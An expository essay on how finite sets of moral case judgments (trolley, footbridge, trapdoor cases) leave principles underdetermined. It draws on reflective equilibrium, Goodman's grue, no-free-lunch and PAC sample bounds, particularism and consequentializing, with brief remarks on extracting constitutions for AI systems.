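# Underdetermination of Moral Principles by Finite Sets of Case Judgments

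## What it means for verdicts to leave principles open

A list of moral judgments about particular cases underdetermines the principles behind it when more than one set of principles reproduces the whole list. Someone who judges it wrong to lie to a friend about money and wrong to lie to a court may hold that all lying is wrong, or only that it is wrong to lie to people who have a right to the truth. Both principles yield both judgments, but they differ on whether it is wrong to lie to a burglar who asks where the safe is. From the two judgments alone, we cannot tell which principle the person holds, or whether the person holds either.

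A *verdict* is a judgment that a particular act in a particular case is permissible, wrong or better than another. A *principle set* is one or more general statements that yield verdicts on cases, including cases nobody has judged yet. The statements must be general because a mere list of past verdicts would match those verdicts perfectly but be useless for the next case. The *fit* of a principle set is the share of the given verdicts that it reproduces. *Rivals* are different principle sets that fit the same verdicts equally well, or nearly so. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, judgments express a person's moral outlook, while principles are candidate representations of that outlook, and there can be several candidates.

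### Who extracts principles

Ethicists test moral principles against cases to find out what makes acts right or wrong. *Moral Intuition* describes how the philosopher Philippa Foot did this. She examined one theory, the doctrine of double effect, on which a harm that someone merely foresees can be permissible where the same harm, if intended, would not be. To test it, she imagined a doctor who can save five patients by manufacturing a drug, but the process will release a chemical into another patient's room and kill her. The death is a side effect, so the doctrine arguably permits the doctor to go ahead, yet many people find the act wrong. Foot then tried a different principle, that duties to avoid harming people weigh more than duties to aid them.

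Psychologists want principles that predict people's moral judgments, whether or not people should judge that way. *Early ethics*, a study of moral intuition in preschool children, describes several principles that researchers have proposed as innate. The contact principle is that harming someone through physical contact is worse than causing the same harm without it. The intention principle is that harm done to reach a goal is worse than harm caused as a side effect.

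Builders of AI systems have a practical motive for deriving principles from verdicts. People can rate thousands of a model's answers, but those ratings don't specify what the system should do in situations the raters never saw. People can also read, criticise and amend a short list of natural-language principles for judging AI outputs (a *constitution*, in this literature). Typically one language model, the *extractor*, proposes the principles, and an *executor*, which may be another model or a plain counting rule, applies them to cases. The unjudged cases matter most here, because the system will act in them.

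### Five verdicts and three rules

A small example using familiar trolley cases shows the difficulty. Bartels (2008) traces the trolley problem to Foot in 1967 and the footbridge problem to Judith Jarvis Thomson in 1985. Suppose a person has given five verdicts on such cases.

1. It is permissible to divert a runaway trolley so that one person dies and five live.
2. It is wrong to push a man to his death in order to stop the trolley and save the five.
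3. It is wrong to take one patient's organs, killing the patient, to save five others.
4. It is permissible to divert a flood so that one person dies and three live.
5. It is wrong to divert a trolley so that five people die and one lives.

Here are three rules that someone might extract from them.

- **Means rule.** Never use a person's death as a means. Any other act is permissible exactly when it saves more people than it kills.
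- **Contact rule.** Never kill by bodily contact. Any other act is permissible exactly when it saves more people than it kills.
- **Weighing rule.** There is no ban. An act is permissible exactly when the number of people saved exceeds the number of deaths, but a death used as a means counts as ten.

All three principles reproduce all five verdicts. The man on the footbridge and the patient with the organs both die as a means and by bodily contact, and in both cases ten outweighs five. The diverted trolley and the flood involve neither a death as a means nor contact, so only the number of deaths matters, and by that count killing five to save one is also wrong. The table adds two cases that the person has not yet judged.

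| Case | Given verdict | Means rule | Contact rule | Weighing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divert trolley, one dies, five live | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
| Push a man to save five | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Take one patient's organs to save five | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Divert flood, one dies, three live | permissible | permissible | permissible | permissible |
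| Divert trolley, five die, one lives | wrong | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Drop a man through a trapdoor by lever to save five | none yet | wrong | permissible | wrong |
| Push a man to save a thousand | none yet | wrong | wrong | permissible |

In the trapdoor case the man's body stops the trolley, just as it does on the footbridge, but nobody touches him. Only the contact rule permits pulling the lever. Pushing a man to save a thousand breaks both bans, and only the weighing rule permits it, since a thousand exceeds ten. So an AI system that followed the contact rule would pull the lever in the trapdoor case, and one that followed either of the other rules would not, though all three rules came from the same person's verdicts and matched all of them.

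If the person finds both new acts permissible, all three rules fail. This was already possible given the original five verdicts, because a fourth rule, which has no ban and counts a death by bodily contact as ten deaths, also reproduces them. Foot's drug case raises a similar problem. All three rules permit the doctor to manufacture the drug, because the death is a side effect, there is no contact, and five is more than one, but many people call it wrong. Agreement on a new case among the rival rules somebody happens to have written down is weak evidence that the verdict is right.

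Psychologists test more refined versions of the means and contact rules. In *Pushing moral buttons* (2009), Greene, Cushman and colleagues report two factors that may explain why people accept sacrificing one person to save several in some cases but reject it in similar ones. The factors are whether the agent intends the harm as a means and whether the agent harms the victim in a relatively direct way. To study directness, they tested "personal force" instead of bodily contact. Personal force is present when the agent's own muscles generate the force that strikes the victim, as in pushing. They found that personal force influenced judgments but that its effect depended entirely on intention, so a ban based on only one of the factors would misdescribe their subjects' judgments. In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene concedes that even the two factors together do not explain the whole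 pattern of verdicts, though no theory he knew of at the time fitted the data better. With real verdicts, then, the choice is usually between sets of principles that all fit imperfectly.

### When the verdicts can move too

The five verdicts have been fixed so far, but moral philosophers seldom treat them that way. The dominant method in moral philosophy is *reflective equilibrium*, which John Rawls set out in 1971. A person using it adjusts principles and judgments to each other until they agree. The person starts with considered judgments, which are those made when well informed, calm and without a stake in the answer, and then looks for principles that would accommodate and extend them. Where a principle and a judgment clash, the person may revise either. Rawls called even the firmest convictions "provisional fixed points".

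The rule that one should save the greater number reproduces three of the five verdicts, a fit of 0.6, but fails on the footbridge and organ cases. Somebody who finds the rule compelling can keep it and reject those two verdicts, which philosophers call biting the bullet. Peter Singer, as summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, argues that people recoil from the footbridge case because it resembles the close-range violence of our evolutionary past, and that this history has no moral weight. A reader persuaded by Singer will reject the verdict about pushing and have no moral use for the contact rule, even if it predicts most people's verdicts very well. An extraction may therefore be useful for psychology but not for ethics, so anybody judging it needs to know which of the two it was for.

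Rawls distinguished narrow from wide reflective equilibrium. In the *narrow* form, a person matches principles to their initial judgments and smooths out only minor irregularities. In the *wide* form, the person also considers a broad range of alternative principles, the arguments for and against them, and background theories about, for example, psychology or the nature of persons. Extracting principles from a fixed list of verdicts is close to the narrow form. The wide form gives the person more grounds for choosing among principles, but Norman Daniels stressed that a background theory adds such grounds only if it has support beyond the verdicts behind the principle it favours.

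Rawls allowed that the method may not lead even one person to a single answer, let alone everyone who follows it carefully, since the starting judgments and the course of reflection can both affect where it ends. Critics have added that one person may have several equilibria available at the same time. The example supports them, because all five verdicts are consistent with the means rule, and three of them are consistent with the rule of saving the greater number. Allowing verdicts to be revised makes the method more reasonable, but it also admits rival principles that a requirement to fit every verdict would exclude.

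### The same problem in science

Philosophers of science have studied this structure for more than a century. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment can single out the true theory, for two reasons. A hypothesis yields predictions only in combination with other assumptions, such as how the instruments work, so a failed prediction shows that something is mistaken but not what. And even if an experiment did eliminate one theory, that would not prove its competitor, because physicists can never be sure they have thought of every alternative. W. V. O. Quine extended the point in 1951 from physics to all knowledge. He pictured a person's beliefs as a web that touches experience only at its edges, so more than one change to the interior can accommodate any surprising experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* illustrates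 the problem of alternatives with curves. Infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points, and each new point eliminates infinitely many of them but leaves infinitely many others. The entry adds that testing a fundamental theory is rarely much like fitting a curve. Extracting moral principles is closer to curve fitting, since a set of principles is in effect a function from cases to verdicts.

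Dietrich and List (2017), in *What matters and how it matters*, applied the idea to ethics and called it "underdetermination of moral theory by deontic content", where "deontic" means concerning what is permissible, required or forbidden. Baumann's book *The Underdetermination of Moral Theories* develops the analogy, on which Baumann has elsewhere based a sceptical argument about moral truth, with judgments about particular cases in place of observations. The book's chapter *Underdetermination in Science* lists the conditions for an interesting case. There must be two classes of statement, evidence and theories, and the theories must imply the evidence without being implied by it. The theories must also really conflict, which rules out pairs that differ only in notation, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit. The three rules meet these conditions, since each implies the five verdicts,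 the verdicts imply none of them, and no two of them can both be right about the trapdoor and the thousand.

However, principle sets that fit the verdicts equally well need not be equally well supported. The same chapter gives the example of a creationist who says that God made the earth in 4004 BC and planted older-looking fossils to deceive us. That story can match every observation geologists make, but no geologist considers it as well confirmed as an old earth. Likewise, someone may think it absurd that touching a victim should matter morally and so give the contact rule a low *prior*, meaning the plausibility a principle set has before anyone considers the verdicts. That may be entirely reasonable, but it is a further assumption that does not come from the five verdicts.

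### Ties that a new case can break, and ties that none can

The three rules are an example of *transient underdetermination* because they give the same verdicts on every case judged so far but different verdicts on some further case. At most one of them can fit the verdicts on both the trapdoor case and the case of the thousand.

New verdicts may break the tie only temporarily. Suppose the person calls both new acts wrong, so that only the means rule remains. A revised weighing rule that counts a death used as a means as a thousand deaths also fits all seven verdicts, because a thousand lives saved do not exceed a thousand deaths. A verdict on pushing a man to save a million could decide between the two rules, but if the person called that wrong too, a heavier weight would restore the tie. The philosopher of science Kyle Stanford uses the term *recurrent* for this pattern, in which each tie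 breaks but another rival turns up that fits the enlarged evidence. His examples come from the history of science, where usually nobody had yet conceived of the later theory.

In *permanent underdetermination*, by contrast, rival principles yield the same verdict on every possible case, a relation called *extensional equivalence*, and differ only in why the verdicts hold. Suppose two people both accept the means rule, one because she thinks that using a man's death treats him as a tool, the other because he thinks that God forbids it. They will reach the same verdict on every possible trolley case. Some philosophers claim they can construct an extensionally equivalent rival to nearly any moral theory, for example by recasting a theory of duties as a theory about good outcomes. According to Baumann's introduction to *Scientific Underdetermination and the Analogy to Ethics*, moral theories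 should both yield the correct verdicts and explain them. Permanent rivals do equally well on verdicts, so they can be compared only on how well they explain them.

Reflective equilibrium may itself encourage such ties. In *Looking Back and Ahead*, the book's closing chapter, Baumann suggests that because the method gives weight to people's existing judgments, it will move theories from different schools towards the same verdicts, while each school keeps its own explanation. He describes this as little more than a guess.

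Permanent ties are harmless to somebody who only needs to know what to do, because identical verdicts on every case mean identical conduct. Transient ties are dangerous because the choice of principle can change what happens, as when the choice between the means rule and the contact rule decides whether the man falls through the trapdoor. A transient tie is also easy to mistake for a permanent one. *The Big Picture in Normative Ethics*, also from Baumann's book, points out that a theorist who copies every feature another theory treats as relevant will also match it on unforeseen cases, such as how to treat a conscious artificial intelligence (Baumann's example). A theorist who copies only the verdicts known so far may not, and an extractor with only a list of verdicts is in the same position.

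### Noise and disagreement are separate problems

Underdetermination is a separate problem from unreliable verdicts. One study found that the order and framing of cases swayed even professional philosophers, and that neither reflection nor expertise on the topic reduced the effect. If someone condemns pushing the man on Monday and allows it on Thursday, asking again in varied orders and wordings will help to show how noisy that verdict is. But even if a person were certain of all five verdicts and gave the same ones a hundred times, the choice between means, contact and weighing would be just as open. Baumann says explicitly that moral underdetermination does not depend on any defect in the judgments, such as vagueness or a lack of agreement.

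Disagreement between people is different from underdetermination. *Sociocultural Influences on Moral Judgments* compared Russian and Western men and women of several age groups. Every group judged harm used as a means worse than harm as a foreseen side effect, and harm by contact worse than harm without it, though gender, age and culture accounted for some of the variation. When two people give different verdicts on the footbridge case, there are two lists of verdicts, and someone has to decide which to use or how to combine them. Each list still fits more than one principle. Even people who have agreed on every case so far may hold different principles without knowing it, until they consider a case where those principles give different verdicts, such as one where a trapdoor drops the man from the footbridge.

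Noise makes underdetermination worse because we can no longer require principles to match every verdict. If one of the five verdicts might be a mistake, a set of principles that reproduces the other four becomes a candidate again. One such set is "Doctors must never kill a patient; otherwise save the greater number", which gets only the footbridge case wrong.

Anyone who extracts principles from verdicts, or judges an extraction, therefore has several tasks, and their order matters. It makes sense to start by asking how many principle sets fit a list of verdicts of a given length, and how many more verdicts it would take to decide between them. The next step is to consider the rivals that no case could separate, and what mathematical work on inferring goals from choices has established about the limits of such evidence. One can then look for the remaining rivals by collecting the models that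 fit equally well, running the extraction several times and measuring agreement, and testing whether the principles reflect the verdicts or the values of the language model that wrote them down. Once these rivals are found, one can compare them on extreme and unprecedented cases and choose new cases to put to the judges. If cases can't settle the choice, one can turn to simplicity and the other theoretical virtues, and then to the question of what to believe and do while more than one principle set remains.

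## Counting the principles that fit, and the verdicts needed to settle between them

Counting the principles that fit a list of verdicts requires a fixed way of describing cases. The simplest is a list of yes-or-no features, such as whether the act uses a death as a means. With k features there are 2^k kinds of case, because each added feature doubles the number of combinations. A *verdict pattern* assigns "permissible" or "wrong" to every kind, so there are 2^(2^k) patterns. Each verdict on a new kind of case eliminates half of the remaining patterns, so after a person has judged n kinds, 2^(2^k − n) patterns still fit.

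Suppose the cases in the trolley example are described by three features: whether the act uses a death as a means, whether the agent kills by bodily contact, and whether the act saves more people than it kills. These features give eight kinds of case and 256 possible patterns of verdicts. The person's five verdicts cover only three of the eight kinds, because the footbridge and organ cases are of one kind and the diverted trolley and flood cases are of another. That leaves 2^(8 − 3), or 32, patterns that fit. In the trapdoor case, a death is used as a means without contact, and none of the five verdicts covers that kind. Pulling the lever is wrong under 16 of the 32 patterns and permissible under the other 16.

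The patterns that fit the verdicts always split evenly on the trapdoor kind, because each can be paired with another that differs from it only on that kind and also fits. The same reasoning holds for any unjudged kind and any number of features. With five features there are 32 kinds of case and about 4.3 billion patterns. If a person judges 20 distinct kinds, 12 remain, and 2^12 = 4,096 patterns fit all 20 verdicts. On any one of the 12 unjudged kinds, 2,048 of these patterns make the act wrong and 2,048 make it permissible. A verdict on one of these kinds halves the number of patterns that fit, but the split on each of the other 11 stays even. A single pattern remains only once the person has judged all 32 kinds, which leaves no kinds to predict.

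These are counts of patterns, not principle sets. Principle sets that agree on every possible case share one pattern and are counted once, even though no verdict could settle between them. Most patterns have no description much shorter than a full list of verdicts, so no sensible extractor would propose them. But the 20 verdicts can't be the reason for rejecting them, because all 4,096 patterns fit those verdicts.

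### Why some restriction is unavoidable

Machine learning researchers call the general result "no free lunch". Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with someone who uses the temperature, colour and smell of a bowl of oatmeal to predict whether it will be tasty. Those three features give eight kinds of bowl. Once the person has tasted six kinds, there are four possible patterns of tasty and not tasty for the other two. Any method of prediction gets both right under one pattern, one right under two, and neither right under the last. Its average error is therefore one half, whether it extrapolates from past experience or always predicts the opposite. David Wolpert, who published the original theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average.

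The result still applies if we hold back some of the verdicts as a test and keep the principle set that predicts them best. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two scientists choosing among the same favourite algorithms. One picks the algorithm that did best on held-back data, and the other picks the one that did worst. Weighted by performance, the second scientist, who seems bound to lose, wins on as many patterns as the first.

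The average gives every pattern equal weight, however, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. If a person had condemned a hundred lies, we would still have to put the chance that she condemns a new kind of lie at one half. Nobody believes this about moral judgment, and they object that Wolpert gives no adequate reason for the equal weights. They defend a weaker claim, that no method working from data alone succeeds in every situation where some other method would. *Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) proves one version. For any learner that sees fewer than half as many examples as there are possible cases, there is a task that some rule performs perfectly but on which the learner has at least a one-in-seven chance of getting an eighth or more of cases wrong.

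A learner therefore needs an *inductive bias*, a restriction or preference that it has before it sees the data. One simple form is a fixed set of admissible rules, called a hypothesis class and written H. Without an inductive bias, a learner can choose a rule that repeats the known answer for every case in the sample and answers "no" to everything else. In an example from Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, such a rule fits the sample perfectly but gets about half of all cases wrong.

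Goldblum and colleagues (2023) note in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* that how much the theorem matters in practice depends on how well a learner's bias matches the problems it meets. For moral verdicts, it therefore matters whether people's judgments follow the type of rule that the extraction allows.

Suppose we allow only rules of the form "an act is permissible exactly when all of these features are present or absent as stated". Such a rule can require, forbid or ignore each feature, so three features give 3^3 = 27 rules. Only three of these fit the five trolley verdicts: the means rule, the contact rule, and a rule that bans both killing as a means and killing by contact. The restriction has cut the candidates from 32 to three, and two more verdicts would decide among them. One is on the trapdoor, and the other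 is on a case of contact without a death as a means, such as shoving a bystander off a narrow platform, to his death, to reach a switch that saves five. If only the trapdoor is wrong, the means rule remains; if only the shove is wrong, the contact rule remains; and if both are wrong, the double ban remains.

But the weighing rule was never among the 27, because it depends on how many people the act saves. This class can't express the principle of somebody who would push one man to save a thousand, so the extraction won't find it however many verdicts it uses. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David describe a tradeoff in which a larger class is more likely to contain the right rule but needs more examples, because it also contains more wrong rules that happen to fit.

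### How many verdicts are enough

Once we restrict the class of principles, we can calculate how many verdicts are enough to find a rule that is probably approximately correct. "Approximately" means that the rule errs on at most a small share of cases, ε, and "probably" means that the chance of failing to find such a rule is at most δ. Leslie Valiant introduced this kind of analysis in his 1984 paper "A Theory of the Learnable", whose influence Servedio (2025) describes in *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory*.

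The derivation in Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David is short. Call a principle bad if it errs on more than a share ε of the cases that some source produces. The chance that a bad principle gets one random case right is less than 1 − ε. The chance that it gets m independent random cases right is therefore less than (1 − ε)^m, which is at most exp(−εm). The class H contains at most |H| bad principles, so the chance that any of them fits all m verdicts is at most |H| exp(−εm). Requiring this to be no more than δ and solving for m gives

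m ≥ (1/ε)(ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With that many random cases, the probability is at least 1 − δ that every principle in H that fits them all will err on at most a fraction ε of further cases from the same source.

The table gives the result for three classes when there are ten features and ε and δ are both 0.05. The last class contains every 100-word text from a vocabulary of 10,000 words, as a rough stand-in for a short constitution. Its result depends on the assumption that the executor always reaches the same verdict from the same text and case.

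| Admissible principles | Size of the class | Random verdicts that suffice |
|---|---|---|
| All of these features present or absent | 3^10 = 59,049 | about 280 |
| Any verdict pattern on ten features | 2^1,024 | about 14,256 |
| Any text of 100 words | 10,000^100 | about 18,500 |

Because the bound depends on the logarithm of the size of the class, doubling the number of principles requires only about 14 more verdicts here. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to extract principles in ordinary language, though finding the text that fits is a separate problem. The bound also limits how much the principles that fit the verdicts can differ. If two of them each err on at most 5% of cases, they disagree on at most 10%, since one of them is wrong wherever they disagree.

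The formula's 14,256 verdicts are far more than the 1,024 kinds of case that ten features allow, and a person could simply judge each kind once. The bound is so high because random draws repeat kinds already judged, and because it has to hold for even the least favourable source of cases. Fewer verdicts will often be enough. If all 1,024 kinds were equally common, for example, somewhat over 3,000 random verdicts would do.

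It also assumes that the verdicts contain no mistakes and that some principle in H is exactly right. These conditions seldom hold for real verdicts. For the general case, Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David give a bound of (2/ε²) ln(2|H|/δ), which guarantees only that the best-fitting principle's error rate will be at most ε higher than that of the best principle in H. For the 59,049 simple principles, this raises the requirement from about 280 verdicts to about 11,740.

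Most importantly, the guarantee covers only cases that come from the same source as the judged ones. Suppose the verdicts concern everyday situations, of which one in a thousand involves using somebody's death as a means. A principle could be wrong about every one of those and still meet the 5% limit. The bound would not apply to an AI system that later faced such situations often, or faced extreme ones. It also does not apply to a typical list of philosophers' examples, because philosophers design cases to be difficult and do not sample them at random. A well-chosen case can rule out far more principles than a random one, as the trapdoor and the shove did above, but a good fit on chosen cases does not show how often a principle errs elsewhere.

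### How the choice of features favours some principles

All of these counts took the features as given. In the running example of Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's textbook, a newcomer to an island wants to predict which papayas are tasty. Before tasting any, the newcomer must decide which features to record, and chooses colour and softness because of past experience with other fruit. Someone describing moral cases must also choose which features to record. On the three trolley features, pushing a man to save five and pushing a man to save a thousand are the same kind of case, so none of the 256 patterns can treat them differently. Adding a fourth feature, whether the act saves more than ten times as many people as it kills, gives 12 possible kinds of case (four of the 16 combinations are contradictory). Now 512 patterns fit the same five verdicts, including the weighing rule.

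Treating similar cases alike does not avoid the choice, because similarity depends on which features count. If every pattern of verdicts counts equally, any two different kinds of case get matching verdicts under exactly half of the patterns, so the trapdoor case is no more like the footbridge than like the flood. Satosi Watanabe made a similar point in the 1960s with his "theorem of the ugly duckling", which Sterkenburg and Grünwald mention as a precursor of no free lunch.

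The philosopher Nelson Goodman gave the problem its best-known form. He called a thing *grue* if it is observed before some chosen future date and is green, or if it is not observed before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The same evidence therefore supports "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", but the first implies that emeralds first examined after the date will be green, and the second that they will be blue. So even if we knew that past patterns would continue, we would not know what to expect, because past observations fit many patterns.

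A moral version is easy to construct. A death is a *meffect* if somebody judges the case before 2030 and the death is a means, or if nobody judges the case before 2030 and the death is a side effect. The rule "Never cause a meffect; any other act is permissible exactly when it saves more people than it kills" reproduces all five trolley verdicts. But for cases that people first judge in 2030 or later, it forbids diverting the trolley and permits pushing the man.

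A natural objection is that "meffect" is contrived because its definition mentions a date. Goodman answered the same objection about "grue" by arguing that which words need a date in their definitions depends on the language we start from. The reverse of a meffect, a *seans*, is a side effect if somebody judges the case before 2030, and otherwise a means. A person who grew up with "meffect" and "seans" would need a date to define our word "means", as "a meffect if somebody judges the case before 2030, and otherwise a seans". Goodman concluded that "green" differs from "grue" in its entrenchment, because people have used "green" in many successful predictions and have never used "grue".

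In ethics the entrenched words include "means", "consent" and "promise", and it is sensible to start with them. But this favors principles that the existing moral vocabulary can state briefly, and some moral progress has consisted of noticing features that had no name. Preferring simpler principles doesn't remove the difficulty, because how simple a principle looks also depends on the vocabulary.

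In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, Saul Kripke raised a related puzzle about rules. He defined an operation, "quus", that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. If a person has only ever added numbers below 57, all their past answers fit both "plus" and "quus". Goodman's problem is about what to predict, whereas Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about which operation the person meant. So asking people to state their principle doesn't fully solve the extraction problem. If someone answers "never use a death as a means", those words also have only a finite history of use, and an executor must still extend them to new cases.

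### The doubt that any finite principle fits

Everything so far assumes that there is a principle to find. *Moral particularists*, of whom Jonathan Dancy is the most prominent, doubt this. Their central claim is the *holism of reasons*, which holds that a consideration that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or count against it, in another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* gives an example from ordinary belief. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to think it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that swaps red and blue, it is a reason to think the thing is blue. In a moral example, wiping the sweat from a person's brow is usually considerate, but if the person is a torturer at work, the considerateness is no reason to do it.

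Particularists expect that anyone trying to state an exact moral principle will have to add clauses without end. "Keep your promises" fails when the promised act is immoral, so the principle becomes "keep promises to do what is not immoral". It then needs another clause for promises made under duress, and there is no obvious place to stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) lists particularist views that range from denying that there are any moral principles to Richard Holton's view that a principle explains each moral truth but no finite set explains them all.

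Holism alone does not rule out a finite principle. In many of the 32 patterns that fit the trolley verdicts, contact makes an act wrong in one setting and permissible in another, yet each pattern is definite. Critics of particularism argue more generally that a reason can count for an act in one case and against it in another in a regular way that a principle could state. With finitely many yes-or-no features, every pattern can be stated finitely, even if only as a list. A particularist therefore has to say either that no finite set of features is enough or that such a list is not a principle. Most philosophers on both sides accept the second claim, because a huge list includes irrelevant facts and doesn't explain why any act is wrong.

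Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, answer the particularists with an argument about language. They begin with how verdicts change as we learn more facts. We judge an act wrong when we hear that it broke a promise, right when we learn that it saved a life, and wrong again when we learn that many more people died as a result. People learn to use "right" and "wrong" from a limited number of examples, then apply the words to new cases in ways others can follow. If right acts had no describable pattern in common, it is hard to see what people could have learned from the examples. Jackson, Pettit and Smith also argue that a word must apply to things because of how those things are. Particularists who hold that right acts share no descriptive feature or "shape" seem to deny this, though Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, offers them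 a limited defence.

Particularists reply that competence need not consist in grasping such a pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares moral concepts to the word "and", which is used differently in "two and two make four" and "John and Mary lifted the boulder". Competent speakers handle such uses, including new ones, without deriving them from a core meaning. Similarly, a moral judge learns from past cases what a feature might contribute to the next one, but those cases don't determine what it must contribute.

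Jackson, Pettit and Smith's argument from language makes it likely that moral verdicts have some pattern that people can learn, since without a shared bias, learners who had seen different examples would diverge on new cases. It does not follow that anyone can write the pattern down in a page of English. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David's examples of a finite class include all the rules that a computer program of up to a billion bits can implement. The sample-size bound applies to that class too, though it requires an enormous number of examples, but most of the rules would be unreadable. Extraction needs principles that are short as well as learnable, and the argument from language supports only learnability.

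Anyone extracting principles can look for the trouble that particularists predict. If each new batch of verdicts forces another exception into the principle set, the set's perfect fit to earlier batches is weak evidence that it will fit the next one. If the exceptions stop while the new cases remain varied, that is some evidence of a finite principle. Endless exceptions would not prove the particularists right, however, because a poor choice of features can also produce them. For example, if the judges cared about whether someone was used as a means, a researcher who recorded only bodily contact and the numbers of people saved and killed would have to add an exception for every trapdoor case.

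## Rivals that no case could separate

Some rival principles give the same verdict in every possible case and differ only in how they explain it. New cases cannot settle the disagreement between them, so it is useful to identify such rivals before collecting more verdicts.

Moral philosophers have studied such ties mostly by comparing consequentialism and deontology. *Consequentialists* hold that whether an act is right depends on how its outcome compares with those of the alternatives. *Deontologists* hold that some acts, such as breaking a promise or killing an innocent person, can be wrong even when they would have the best outcome. Dougherty (2011), in *Agent-neutral deontology*, argues that the two sides need not disagree about any case, although textbooks usually present their dispute as one about cases.

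### Turning a rule into a ranking of outcomes

To *consequentialize* a theory is to construct a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts. In 1993, James Dreier described how to do this by building the features of acts that the original theory treats as relevant into the consequences. The means rule bans using a person's death as a means and otherwise permits an act exactly when it saves more people than it kills. Consequentializing it takes four steps.

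1. List what the rule treats as relevant. This is whether the agent uses a death as a means, how many people the act saves and how many it kills.
2. Count those facts as part of the outcome. The outcome of an act here is everything that would be the case if the agent did it, including the fact that the agent did it. If someone pushes the man off the footbridge, the outcome is a world in which five people live, one dies, and the agent has used his death.
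3. Rank the outcomes so that the acts the rule permits lead to the highest-ranked ones.
4. Tell the agent to bring about an outcome that no available alternative outranks.

One obvious ranking for the third step is close to the means rule but not equivalent to it. This ranking puts every outcome in which the agent uses a death as a means below every outcome in which the agent does not, and otherwise prefers fewer deaths. It reproduces all five trolley verdicts and agrees with the means rule about the trapdoor and about pushing a man to save a thousand. The two differ when diverting a trolley would kill one person and save one. The outcomes tie, so the ranking permits diverting, but the means rule forbids it because diverting must save more people than it kills. The ranking also makes it wrong to stand by when diverting would save five people and kill one, which is too strict if the means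 rule judges only interventions and so always permits standing by.

A ranking that matches the rule exactly needs only two levels. The upper level contains every outcome in which the agent stands by or intervenes in a way the rule allows, and the lower level contains the rest. Since standing by is always possible, the agent can always reach the upper level, and the permissible acts are exactly those that reach it. The general method is to rank the outcome of every act that the original theory permits above the outcome of every alternative that it forbids. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* calls this the Footian Procedure, after Philippa Foot.

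The result is a consequentialist theory that gives the same verdicts as the means rule but explains them differently. Under the means rule, pushing the man is wrong because it uses his death as a means. The consequentialist theory also counts the push as wrong, but because it leads to a world that ranks lower, since in that world the agent has used a death as a means.

### Why the ranking must depend on who acts and when

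Traditional consequentialists would not accept the two-level ranking because it refers to "the agent". They rank outcomes from no particular person's point of view, so a killing is equally bad whoever commits it. Suppose that by killing one person as a means, an agent can prevent five other people from each doing the same to someone else. The means rule forbids this, but an impersonal ranking puts one such killing above five. Giving each killing a greater weight does not change the result. If each counts as 100 units of badness, the totals are 100 if the agent kills and 500 if not, so on this ranking the agent should still kill.

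Giving one person's acts extra weight also fails. *Going Algorithmic*, another chapter of Baumann's book on moral underdetermination, shows this with an example about promises. Suppose P can either keep her promise or break it so that R can keep two of his. Many deontologists think she should keep it. Counting her promise for more than both of R's would give that verdict. But then R, in the reverse situation, should break his promises so that P can keep hers, and those deontologists think he should keep his own too. No single ranking can put P's promise both above and below R's, so consequentializers give each agent a separate ranking. The world where P keeps her promise is then better relative to P, but it may not be better *for* her, since keeping the promise may leave her worse off.

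A ranking for each agent still gives the wrong answer when the agent's own future acts are at stake. Suppose someone will kill five people as a means next year unless they kill one today. If their ranking counts all of their own killings, it favours killing today, but deontological theories typically forbid this too. Hurley explains in *Consequentializing and Deontologizing* that Jennie Louise and others solve the problem by also making the ranking relative to the time of action. The table shows how many killings each ranking counts if the agent kills one person now and if the agent refuses.

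| Killings that the ranking counts | Killing one now prevents five by others | Killing one now prevents five by the agent later |
|---|---|---|
| Anybody's | 1 if the agent kills, 5 if not | 1 if the agent kills, 5 if not |
| The agent's own | 1 if the agent kills, 0 if not | 1 if the agent kills, 5 if not |
| The agent's own at the time of acting | 1 if the agent kills, 0 if not | 1 if the agent kills, 0 if not |

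Only the bottom row gives the deontologist's verdict in both columns.

Mark Schroeder objects that he understands "good" and "good for" but not "good relative to", so he can't see why making things worse relative to oneself should be wrong. Dreier answers that it seems fitting for another parent to prefer her children's safety to that of yours, and for you to prefer the reverse. This makes the idea intelligible but moves it away from the ordinary notion of a good outcome, which gave consequentialism much of its appeal. *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* offers a way to avoid the relative notion by ranking states of affairs as the agent would describe them in the first person.

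### How far the recipe reaches

Douglas Portmore's *deontic equivalence thesis* is that any remotely plausible non-consequentialist theory has a consequentialist counterpart with the same verdicts. He defends the claim in *Consequentializing moral theories* (2007), and elsewhere specifies that the verdicts must match in every possible world. Dreier's version, the *extensional equivalence thesis*, is that each plausible moral view has a consequentialist equivalent that agrees with it about every act. Both philosophers match each theory with its own counterpart, which has its own ranking of outcomes, and neither thinks that a single consequentialist theory matches them all.

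Brown (2011), in *Consequentialize This*, examines which theories the recipe fails for. He writes R_i(A) for the options in a set A that a theory permits agent i to choose, where each option is a possible world. He calls a theory consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of worlds such that R_i(A) always consists of the top-ranked options in A. The ranking must be complete, meaning that it compares any two worlds, and transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. Brown proves that a theory is consequentialist in this sense exactly when it meets three conditions.

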